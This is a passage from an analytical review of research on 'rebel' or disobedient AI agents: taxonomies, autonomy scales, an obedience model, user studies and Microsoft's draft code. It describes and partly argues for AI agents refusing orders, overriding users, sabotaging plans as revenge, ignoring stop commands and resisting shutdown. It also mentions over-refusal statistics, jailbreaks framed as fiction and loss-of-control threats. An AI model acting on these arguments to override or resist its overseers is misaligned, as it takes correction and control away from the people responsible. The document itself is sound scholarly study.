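Each step of such a plan makes a later step possible. The warden's approval, for instance, leads to the trial at which Smith can testify. If the player denies the trial, Smith can't testify, so his program looks for another route to exoneration, finds none and drops the goal. Either revenge or justice can then become his new goal, and the story continues.

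Amos-Binks and colleagues define the three kinds of behaviour by what they do to other plans:

- Betrayal: two agents have a shared plan, and one of them, pursuing a different goal, does something that prevents a later step of the shared plan. The warden denies the trial because he now wants to retire rich.
- Revenge: an agent has had to reconsider its intentions because of another agent's unexpected action, and adopts a plan that ruins one of the offender's own plans. Smith puts errors into the accounts of the warden's embezzlement scheme, so the warden can't retire rich.
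- Justice: the agent has been wronged in the same way, but its goal is for justice to be served on the offender, in whatever form the prevailing system of values provides. Smith reports the scheme to the US tax authority, which investigates, and the warden is convicted.

According to Amos-Binks and colleagues, revenge deliberately subverts a system of values, whereas justice adheres to it. Their formal definition of revenge is broader than this explanation, because it requires Smith's plan to ruin the warden's plan but doesn't require Smith to want that result. Suppose Smith escapes after losing his trial, and the search for him uncovers the embezzlement. If his plan includes that effect, the escape counts as revenge even if he only wanted to get out.

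The definitions of revenge and justice can also overlap. The warden's conviction stops him from retiring rich, just as the accounting errors do. If the conviction counts as an effect of Smith's plan, reporting the warden satisfies both definitions.

In their 2019 paper, Amos-Binks and colleagues proposed checking their definitions by having readers rate possible answers to questions about the story. For "Why did Smith want revenge?", readers should rate "Because Smith was betrayed" as a good answer and "Because he wanted to be exonerated" as a bad one. The test would show whether readers understand revenge as a new goal rather than another step towards exoneration. They left both this experiment and a working implementation to future research.

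### Classifying the story

Amos-Binks and colleagues classify betrayal, revenge and justice as explicit, inward and reactive. They count even Smith's hidden errors as explicit. They call all three inward because each rebel changes its own behaviour rather than preventing someone else from behaving in a certain way.

This works well for the betrayal. Smith requests a trial and the warden openly refuses, which is ordinary noncompliance. But a human player makes that decision, and Aha and Coman define rebel agents as AI agents, so the warden would qualify only if a program controlled him.

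Revenge doesn't fit "inward" well, because by definition it interferes with another agent's plan. Smith's grievance is about what the warden did, so his revenge is better described as outward. It is also proactive if "reactive" means rejecting a request, because the warden hasn't asked Smith to let him retire rich. Amos-Binks and colleagues call it reactive because the warden's betrayal provoked it, but by that standard nearly every rebellion would be reactive, including Cara's protest campaign.

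The revenge therefore comes closest to the implicit, outward, proactive cell, though "implicit" fits only loosely because Smith doesn't want the warden to infer any protest from the errors. If the warden had ordered Smith to keep accurate accounts, the errors would also be secret noncompliance.

The report to the tax authority is also outward and proactive. Smith tells the authority exactly what is wrong but tells the warden nothing, so whether the report counts as explicit or implicit depends on whether the observer is the authority or the warden. In most of the 2017 examples of open protest, the rebel confronts the Interactor directly. A delivery robot could similarly report a blocked fire exit to the fire service without speaking to the employee who blocked it. That would affect the employee very differently from a spoken objection, but the classification would show the difference only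 if it recorded who received the complaint.

### Chains of rebellion

When the warden refuses the trial, he is the rebel and Smith is the Interactor. They swap roles when Smith takes revenge. Smith wouldn't have sought revenge or justice if the warden hadn't betrayed him. Amos-Binks and colleagues call this a chain of rebellion and observe that the 2017 framework doesn't capture it.

Classifying each act separately loses that connection. Smith's revenge would get the same labels as sabotage against a warden who had always treated him well. To keep the connection, an observer would have to record which earlier act each rebellion responds to, as well as who rebelled against whom.

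In a friendlier example from Boggs and colleagues, one herbicide drone warns another about an endangered plant. The warned drone changes from Interactor to rebel and refuses to spray, but it doesn't retaliate. The operator would still benefit from knowing about the warning. If the plant turned out to be a common weed, the operator would need to correct the drone that misidentified it, not just the one that refused to spray.

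Amos-Binks and colleagues also suspect that revenge falls outside the framework because it isn't constructive. Aha and Coman describe Cara's rebellions as mainly supporting something, such as safety or solidarity, whereas Smith may only be trying to hurt the warden.

This objection is stronger against the list of motives than against the three dimensions. One can say whether a vengeful act is open or hidden without approving of it, and the 2017 definition of a rebel agent doesn't require a good cause. But the list of motives has no obvious place for revenge, since moving the plot along and making Smith believable are the designer's purposes rather than Smith's.

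### The drone at the crash

In the crash scenario of Dannenhauer and colleagues, a drone delivering a package sees a serious car accident. It has a strong motivation to preserve life, so it sets the delivery aside and airlifts the driver to a nearby hospital. Carrying the driver uses so much fuel that the drone can't complete the delivery, and it returns to where it started. Dannenhauer and colleagues acknowledge that current drones may not be able to lift a person.

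They call the rescue a rebellion against the delivery goal. But they also distinguish rebellion from earlier research on goal reasoning, in which agents changed their goals because of unexpected events or opportunities. A car crash is an unexpected event, and they introduce the scenario as an unexpected opportunity, so by their own distinction the rescue looks like an ordinary change of goal.

Mohammad and colleagues note a similar overlap between their own work and research on agents built around beliefs, desires and intentions, which addresses the same problems in different terms. These agents may postpone a goal until a more suitable time or drop one that is inconsistent with others, and this behavior can be described without calling it rebellion.

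What happens to the assigned goal is a better guide than what prompted the change. Dannenhauer and colleagues write that the drone abandons or suspends its delivery, but these are different decisions. If the drone expects to have enough fuel to deliver the package after taking the driver to the hospital, it has only changed the order of its tasks. The underwater vehicle that hid from a hostile ship and then resumed its survey did much the same. If the drone can foresee that the rescue will use up its fuel, it abandons the delivery when it lifts the driver, and so rejects its assigned goal.

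It is unclear from the scenario whether the drone predicted the fuel problem. When the operator asks why it didn't deliver the package after the hospital trip, the drone replies that the driver's weight drained its fuel faster than normal and that it couldn't find a feasible plan. That answer would be true either way. To find out, the operator would have to ask how much fuel the drone had expected to have when it left the hospital.

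The drone passes Arnold and colleagues' test for true disobedience because the delivery is one of its goals and it can explain the failure to complete it. It might not be a moral rebel under Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' framework, which assumes that agents track their assigned tasks, evaluate alternatives and deliberately change course for moral reasons. A drone with a fixed rule to help at every accident wouldn't evaluate alternatives. The 2017 definition has no such requirement, so a drone could still count as a rebel for following that rule.

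Mirsky argues that disobedience concerns an AI's interaction with its user, not with its developers. By that standard the drone is disobedient even though it explains that it was "programmed to prevent the loss of human life". The operator asked for a delivery and didn't get one, regardless of who wrote the rule about saving lives. But if the delivery company had told both the drone and the operator that accidents take priority over deliveries, the drone would be following the company's instructions over the operator's, and rebelling only against the operator.

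Most operators would presumably approve of the rescue, which makes the conflict easy to miss. The conflict would be obvious if the drone called in and the operator replied, "Keep going, an ambulance is two minutes away." If the drone then carried on with the package, it would have considered a rescue but obeyed. Insisting on lifting the driver would be openly refusing an order, and might be a mistake, since an ambulance crew could probably move an injured person more safely.

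In the original scenario, the drone explains itself only when asked. If it knowingly gave up the delivery, its rebellion is implicit, inward and reactive, like that of the rescue vehicle that went to Sheila instead of John.

### What the later framework added

Coman and Aha continued to develop the framework after their 2017 paper. They wrote *Social Attitudes of AI Rebellion* with Benjamin Johnson and Gordon Briggs, and AAAI lists it among the workshop papers for *AI, Ethics, and Society*. In their 2018 article, Coman and Aha discuss two "socio-cognitive dimensions" of rebellion, social awareness and counternarrative intelligence, which they include because refusing to comply has profound social and cognitive implications in human psychology.

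The three dimensions in the table classify an act of rebellion, for example as either inward or outward, whereas these are abilities that an agent could use in any of the eight cells. The Nao might use counternarrative intelligence to justify a refusal to walk, and the patrol robot might use it to persuade its teammate that their orders had changed. A socially aware robot might wait until a client had left the room before objecting, whether to its own task or to its supervisor's conduct.

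The additions are therefore more useful for designing a rebel than for sorting its acts. For example, if a designer gave Smith enough social awareness to realise that the warden no longer trusts him, Smith might hide his errors more carefully. His revenge would be more skilful, but it would fall in the same cell, and its connection with the betrayal would still be missing.

### A scale of agency

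Mirsky instead orders disobedience by how much an agent can decide without a human. The scale has six levels, adapted from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, and each level has its own form of disobedience.

| Level | What the agent normally does | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows a fixed routine | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
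| 1: support | Supports actions that a human performs | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction |
| 2: occasional autonomy | Carries out well-defined subtasks alone | A robot vacuum refuses to keep cleaning because a small animal is in its path |
| 3: limited autonomy | Works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand over to a human | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
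| 4: full autonomy under constraints | Works alone continuously, but a human can override it | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted safety zone in an emergency |
| 5: full autonomy | Works alone in all conditions | A digital farm manager switches to a type of plant outside its original mission |

The agent goes against different things at different levels of the scale. At levels 1 to 3, it goes against the user's choices, commands or control of the task. At level 4, it breaks a standing constraint, such as when a self-driving car exceeds the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical crisis. At level 5, no instructions or constraints remain to override, so Mirsky reasons that disobedience would mean rejecting the agent's persistent mission.

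The scale doesn't rank disobedience by seriousness. A car that briefly exceeds the speed limit on an empty road is at level 4, while one that wrongly takes control from a competent driver is at level 3 and could do much more damage.

Some of the examples don't fit their levels well. Mirsky writes that at level 1 the user still decides whether to accept a correction, but the grammar checker overrides a user who has already said no. This behavior is closer to level 2, where an agent can ignore human input. At level 5, the farm manager changes the crop but still runs the farm, which is a much smaller step than rejecting its whole mission. Rejecting the mission would also conflict with Mirsky's assumption that every agent above level 0 stays committed to its mission and to cooperating with its teammates.

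It can also be unclear whether a level describes an agent or one of its acts. Mirsky places a guide dog at level 2 when it refuses to cross a road and at level 3 when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle, though the dog itself has not become more autonomous. Rebellions are easier to compare if each act is assigned a level and one agent can act at several levels.

Mirsky finds level 3 disobedience mainly in vehicles, including underwater and flying ones. Navigation has clear goals, well-defined rules and reliable sensor data, so a vehicle can often detect when its human operator is making a mistake. Surgery, education and mental health have less clear rules and slower feedback. It might take months to find out whether a tutoring program had helped by taking over a lesson.

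### Comparing the two schemes

Unlike the 2017 classification, the scale distinguishes a reminder from a takeover. The patrol robot's teammate can ignore its correction, but Mirsky's surgical robot stops the operator's work. If the surgical robot announces what it is doing, both rebellions are explicit, outward and proactive under the 2017 classification, but the scale puts the correction at level 1 and the intervention at level 3. A hospital might welcome a robot that gives warnings but refuse to buy one that can interrupt an operation.

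Aha and Coman's 2017 classification distinguishes open refusal from quiet refusal. Suppose one robot vacuum stops near a hamster and announces that there is an animal in the way, while another stops without explanation. Both are at level 2, but the owner of the silent vacuum may think it has jammed and restart it. Aha and Coman would class the announcement as explicit and the silent stop as implicit at most.

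The two schemes also treat hostile agents differently. Mirsky assumes cooperation above level 0, so Smith's revenge doesn't properly fit the scale, however much autonomy he has. Aha and Coman also expect rebels to be cooperative by default, but their three dimensions can still describe an uncooperative act.

Neither scheme gives much weight to the difference between partial compliance and complete refusal. Mirsky gives the example of a wheelchair that blends its user's instructions with objectives such as safe navigation. If the user steers slightly too close to a wall, the wheelchair might follow most of the command and correct the rest. The user still gets where they wanted to go, whereas the vacuum's complete refusal leaves the floor dirty, yet both are level 2 disobedience. In the 2017 classification, both are inward and reactive, if they count as rebellion at all.

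The crash drone's level depends on what its operator has told it. If it only has an order to deliver the package, ignoring that order is level 2 disobedience. If the operator has also forbidden it to carry people, lifting the driver breaks a standing constraint, which is how Mirsky describes level 4 disobedience. In both cases, the drone flies the same route and gives the same explanation, and its refusal to deliver the package stays in the same cell of the 2017 classification.

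## Rebellion as a design feature: the arguments for and against

Aha and Coman think it would often be a mistake for a company that builds delivery robots to make them obey, even though this could avoid most of the problems of rebellion. Besides classifying rebellion, they argue for it in four steps.

1. When people refuse or protest, they often have good purposes, such as ethics, safety and solidarity.
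2. Teams of people and machines need the same things, so any member, human or artificial, should resist actions that undermine them.
3. An agent often has information that its user lacks.
4. An agent that always complies will therefore sometimes do harm it could have avoided.

Aha and Coman do not number these steps, and they leave the last one implicit. They also call rebellion an "unavoidable" step in AI development, but that prediction is not a reason to welcome it, since a designer who agreed could still want to delay rebellion as long as possible.

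### The "positive no"

Aha and Coman use William Ury's phrase "positive no" for Cara's refusals, meaning that they support something rather than merely oppose it. For example, she delays the release to keep users safe.

In science fiction, a robot that refuses an order often goes on to attack people. Aha and Coman point out that the popular story of a "robot uprising" depicts the rebel as prone to violence and at least as intelligent as humans. The Nao robot that declined to walk off a ledge was not prone to violence and was less intelligent than a human.

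Some fiction is closer to the real problems. Mirsky traces the behavior of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that overrides and endangers its crew, to a conflict between keeping the mission secret and obeying the crew. A drone with one directive about storms and another about collisions could also face a conflict its designers had not resolved, without wanting to rebel against them.

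There is some evidence that people like a positive no. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) had 54 people read short scenes in which someone gives a robot a risky order. In one scene, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Each participant read one of three responses: the robot lifts the crate, refuses because it is worried about hurting someone, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly instead.

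Participants rated their trust in the obedient robots at an average of 2.84 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.11 for the robots that expressed concern and 6.20 for those that offered an alternative. They also rated the robots that offered an alternative as the safest. But the order was clearly risky in all ten scenes, so every refusal was right, and the study doesn't show how people would react to a robot that politely refused a safe order. Most participants were young adults in Ukraine, and Kuzmenko and Shvai want to repeat the study with a more varied group.

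### Whether a program has the standing to refuse

Cara's refusal carries some weight because she is a trained engineer who may lose her job over it, and her colleagues can hold her responsible if she is wrong. A robot does not risk a career by refusing. Slavkovik and colleagues write that machines "exist to ultimately do our bidding", although they also think a machine that always did so would be less useful and possibly unsafe. If a robot is a tool, it seems to have no right to overrule its owner.

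However, other people's rights can also justify a robot's refusal. If the delivery robot won't block a fire exit, it protects the people who may need the exit, and they have a claim against the owner whether or not the robot does. This argument supports refusals for safety reasons and many ethical ones, but not refusals for self-actualization, because nobody else suffers if the robot makes a dull trip. The human analogy therefore supports some of Aha and Coman's motives much better than others.

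A program may also lack Cara's ability to tell a dangerous flaw from a cosmetic one, and may apply a badly written rule to both. Even in human teams, members don't all have the same power to resist. A trainee nurse who sees a surgeon making a mistake should say so, but shouldn't take the scalpel. Aha and Coman could accept this, since their sense of "resistance" includes a spoken warning. Their second step then supports giving every agent a way to object, but doesn't settle which agents should be able to do more.

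If a refusal causes harm, someone has to be held responsible. Mirsky notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as agents gain discretion, and cites legal scholars who want new accountability rules for artificial agents instead of copies of the rules for people. Until such rules exist, an operator could blame the designer for a refusal, and the designer could blame the operator for a badly worded order.

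### When the agent knows more, and when it knows less

A drone may see an endangered orchid that its operator can't, which makes the third step easy to accept, but the operator may also know something the drone doesn't, such as that botanists have already moved the orchid's seeds to safety. Unequal information is a reason for the two to talk, and a reason to refuse only if there is no time to talk, nobody answers, or obeying before they talk would cause irreversible harm.

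It is hard to deny that an obedient agent will sometimes do avoidable harm, but a rebel will also do avoidable harm when it refuses a good order. Suppose one order in a hundred is harmful and carrying it out would do 50 points of harm. A rebel refuses 90% of harmful orders and 5% of harmless ones. Over a hundred orders, it prevents 45 points of harm on average and makes about five needless refusals. It therefore prevents much more harm than it causes if each needless refusal does one point of harm, but slightly less than it causes if each does ten.

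These figures are invented, but they show what designers need to find out. A household robot does little damage if it needlessly refuses to fetch a beer, but someone might die if it refuses to bring a defibrillator.

### A robot that second-guesses its owner

An agent can also be wrong about what its user wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, built a mathematical model of a person supervising a robot. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. They both want the outcome that is best for the person, but only the person knows what that is. The value of action a in situation s is:

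R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

Here φ lists the action's features, such as how long it takes and how much noise it makes, and θ lists how much the person cares about each one. Multiplying each feature by its importance and adding up the results gives the value. The robot doesn't know θ and has to infer it from the person's orders.

The person also makes mistakes. The probability of ordering an action is proportional to exp(R/β), where β measures how error-prone the person is. The person nearly always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and gives close to random orders when it is very large. Most of the simulations used a β of 2. At that setting, a person choosing between two routes whose values differ by two points would order the better route about 73% of the time.

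Milli and colleagues compare robots on two measures. Obedience is the probability that the robot does as ordered. The autonomy advantage, written Δ, is how much more value the robot's choices produce, on average, than the person's orders would have:

Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. In the two-route example, a robot that knew θ would correct the 27% of orders that were mistaken and gain two points each time, for an average advantage of about 0.54.

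They proved that the best possible robot, which acts on its average estimate of θ given all the orders so far, never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. As the robot learns, it comes to obey only the best orders. Its eventual advantage is larger when the person makes more mistakes, but it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

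The guarantee that the robot does no worse than if it obeyed every order is weak, because obeying every order is one of the strategies it can choose. The proof also assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person.

The result adds to Aha and Coman's case. Their rebel usually has information that the user lacks, whereas this robot knows less than the person and gains only by correcting the person's slips. But in this model the person can't reply to the robot. A real robot could ask "Did you mean the other route?" and correct most slips without disobeying.

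### Rebellion regret

The advantage can disappear if the robot's list of features is incomplete. Suppose a robot can carry one, two or three boxes, and its owner orders it to carry two because a stack of three would topple. The robot assumes that the owner cares only about the number of boxes. Three is best if the owner wants as many as possible, and one is best if the owner wants as few as possible. Neither preference makes two the best number, so the robot concludes that the order is a mistake and carries one or three.

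Milli and colleagues simulated this problem by giving robots too few or too many features. Robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than blindly obedient robots, which Milli and colleagues call "rebellion regret". Robots with irrelevant features obeyed more than a robot with the correct features but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

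The researchers also found a way for a robot to detect that its list is incomplete. The robot must use the maximum likelihood estimate of θ, the preferences that would make the person's orders most probable. With the right features, it can nearly always find preferences that make a single order the best choice, so it should nearly always obey a first order. In the test, the robot obeyed ten orders without question and checked, for each, whether it would have obeyed had that order come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its list was probably incomplete, so it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

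The box-carrying robot would do badly on this test, which is the correct result. Each order to carry two boxes would look like a mistake to the robot, and after a few such orders it would conclude that its own model was wrong.

But obeying ten orders blindly could be dangerous. Milli and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the model in which each situation is independent of the next, so a bad order spoils only one step, but the robot on the ledge might not survive a bad order. A designer could combine the approaches by starting the robot with a few fixed safety rules and letting it second-guess other orders only after it had passed the test.

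In the long term, Milli and colleagues favour robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but for now they want robots to "err on the side of obedience". This is much more cautious than the approach of Boggs and colleagues, who let their herbicide drone make the final decision.

### Predictability and needless refusals

Rebels are also harder to predict than obedient machines. Kuzmenko and Shvai tested this in their simulator, EED Gym, where an agent receives orders of uncertain risk and can comply, refuse, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. They trained agents with four simulated personalities, then tested them with three new ones under changed conditions, such as risks that were harder to read.

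An agent that always complied caused harm on 70% of risky orders. The trained agents did far better, but their behaviour changed a lot in the new conditions. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the familiar conditions first, then the new ones. Trust is scored from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Risky orders that led to harm | Refusals per episode | Simulated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
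| Ordinary reward | 1.7%, then 9.9% | 14.2, then 27.9 | 0.94, then 0.46 |
| Complying blocked when risk looks high | 1.3%, then 8.3% | 15.6, then 31.2 | 0.99, then 0.58 |
| Reward with a limit on violations | 1.5%, then 8.9% | 16.9, then 30.1 | 0.97, then 0.46 |

All three agents refused about twice as often in the new conditions but still caused more harm. Someone used to such an agent in one workplace would struggle to predict how it would behave in another. The abstract says that blocking risky actions "eliminates unsafe compliance", but the figures don't support this, probably because the agent has only a noisy estimate of the risk.

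The trust scores need careful interpretation because a formula produces them. Harm lowers the score, while safe outcomes and explanations raise it. The formula has no separate penalty for needless refusals, so the simulator can't show how quickly real people would tire of an agent that refused too often.

Being able to ask questions and offer alternatives helped a great deal. When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed both options from the agent trained with the ordinary reward, the harm rate in familiar conditions rose from 1.7% to 5%, and a combined measure of how accurately it chose when to refuse fell from 0.81 to 0.46. This supports what most defenders of rebel agents would reply, that a rebel should be able to do more than refuse.

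A less obvious risk is that someone might use the agent's ability to disobey to get around its safeguards. Mirsky mentions users who bypass language models' safety rules by presenting a harmful request as fiction. Similarly, an employee could persuade the delivery robot that its rule about fire exits is a harmful order it should disobey. Mirsky therefore calls for a second layer of protection, "Level-2 guardrails", around the mechanism for disobedience. A simple version would let the robot use its judgement to refuse an order but never to set aside a safety rule, though this would also rule out some justified exceptions.

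### One word for two kinds of behaviour

Suppose an operator orders a herbicide drone to spray, and the drone warns that there are orchids there and asks for confirmation. The operator confirms, and the drone either sprays or flies away. Aha and Coman would call the drone a rebel in both cases. With a term this broad, arguments for letting a drone question an order could seem to justify letting it refuse one.

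All four steps of their argument support the drone's question about the orchids. They give much less support to the drone flying away once the operator has its information and still insists. The drone may have another reason to keep refusing, for instance if the spray would hit a hiker. But that reason concerns who may impose a risk on whom, and a designer has to argue for it separately.

Slavkovik and colleagues prefer "non-compliance" to "rebellion" because they study only the refusal of explicit commands, whatever the reason. Their term is narrower and less alarming, but neither term distinguishes refusing before being overruled from refusing afterwards.

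Researchers have nonetheless kept the stronger word, "rebellion", in the name of their workshop, Rebellion and Disobedience in AI. A related workshop, RaD-HRI, took place at the 2024 ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, and Briggs, Mirsky and Scheutz helped write its published description. These workshops bring together people who want robots to refuse tactfully, people who model disobedience mathematically and people who study how users react. In March 2026, *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* reported that the idea of constructive rebellion had "gained traction" as a necessary part of safe autonomous systems. That is a fair description of this research community, but the community may underrepresent people who think robots should simply obey, since they have little reason to write papers about rebel agents.

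### Transparent, justifiable and controllable

At the end of *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues credit Mirsky's 2025 article with three requirements for agents that disobey their users:

- Transparent: the agent explains why it is disobeying.
- Justifiable: its reason is clear and rests on defensible principles.
- Controllable: the user can override the disobedience.

They give the authors of that article as Mirsky, Shapiro and Rahwan, but the article in *AI Magazine* has only one author, Reuth Mirsky.

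An agent can be transparent without being justifiable. Coman and colleagues' agent with emotional memories might truthfully explain that it stopped because a traffic cone was the colour of a box it disliked. The user would understand the refusal but have no reason to accept it. An agent that gave deceptive accounts of its rebellions would not be transparent, even if its refusals were sound. Slavkovik and colleagues ask that a justification go beyond an honest explanation and show why the machine could not have decided otherwise.

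How much the agent should explain is partly a practical matter. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which operators performed better and trusted the agent more when they could ask for information when they needed it than when they received it in a fixed sequence. An agent could therefore give its main reason when it refuses and explain the rest if asked.

Controllability takes away the agent's final say. In the experiment by Boggs and colleagues, it would mean setting the drone's readiness to give in at 100%, so the drone would spray whenever the operator insisted. The drone could still delay spraying and make sure the operator knew about the orchids, which is most of what the argument from unequal information requires, but it couldn't protect the hiker from an operator who didn't care.

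Mirsky instead recommends that human designers keep ultimate control over the agent's actions as a "fundamental safeguard". The article also recommends that researchers begin with agents that fully share their human teammates' objectives, and that they define clearly where an agent may act on its own. For example, a surgical robot might act by itself in an emergency, but its developers would set the thresholds for doing so, within the law.

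A robot could satisfy this condition and still refuse to let the surgeon override it during an operation, whereas the version in *R-HTN* would require it to give way. The difference matters most when the user is the source of the danger. Designers can decide in advance that no user may order a robot to drive into a crowd, but they can't foresee every case, and they won't be in the operating theatre to correct the robot if it misreads a scan.

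Slavkovik and colleagues want people to have "the last word" at least sometimes, depending on why the robot refuses. Under their rules, users can't override a refusal that protects bystanders. If the robot refuses because the task would damage it or waste time, users could override it only in an emergency. The user would have to prove their authority to override the machine. If the objection is ethical, social or legal, the user would also have to argue the point with the machine, and the designers would need a rule for ending the argument.

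This seems the most workable of the proposals, but it depends on the robot classifying its own objection correctly. If the robot mistook a cardboard figure for a bystander, no one could overrule it to correct the mistake.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), and Microsoft has asked for comments on it (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026).

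THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

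Aha and Coman call the ability to thrive without strictly following every command an essential part of AI autonomy. The draft puts autonomy below human control, but its rule about failing a task still requires something that Aha and Coman would count as rebellion. If a model can complete a user's task only by breaking a rule, it has to leave the task undone. The nonadaptive drone in *R-HTN* does this when it gives up a destination and waits for new orders.

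The adaptive drone probably complies with the draft's principle too, because it goes around the hazard zone without breaking its directive. Mirsky's warehouse robot would have more trouble complying, because it leaves its permitted area during a fire to carry explosives away from the building. A strict ban on working around the rules would prevent this unless the designers had written an exception for fires.

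### Refusing to act and resisting correction

The draft's two requirements suggest a distinction between refusing to act and resisting correction, which Aha and Coman's three dimensions don't include. When an agent refuses to act, people can still give the job to someone else, switch the agent off or change its rules. An agent that resists correction tries to stop them from taking such steps.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists the more serious danger, "loss of control", in which a model undermines human control by adaptive, deceptive or self-reinforcing means until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. A herbicide drone that won't spray orchids is nowhere near this if it still lands when its operator recalls it. Secretly blocking updates to its software would bring a drone much closer, even if it sprayed whatever it was told to.

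An agent can therefore have the final say over a particular act and still accept correction. The operator can't make the drone spray, but can switch it off and spray the shrub by hand. This gives the operator less control than the user override in *R-HTN*. It may be enough when the operator has another way to do the job, but not for a patient who depends on a single robot for medicine.

The distinction is harder to apply when the order is a correction. If the operator says "stop" and the drone keeps spraying, it has both refused an order and resisted correction. Milli and colleagues mention research on robots that at least obey shutdown commands, but their own model treats such commands like any other order. A robot following that model would ignore "stop" whenever it estimated that carrying on would be better for the person.

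A robot would sometimes be right to resist shutdown. For example, a drone carrying a crash victim to hospital should not cut its motors in mid-air because someone has pressed a button. Designers can handle this case by making the shutdown command land the drone at the nearest safe place, so the drone doesn't have to decide whether to obey. If the drone could reject shutdown whenever it judged its reason good enough, people would lose their protection when its reasoning was faulty, like that of the robot that carries three boxes and thinks it knows what its owner really wants.
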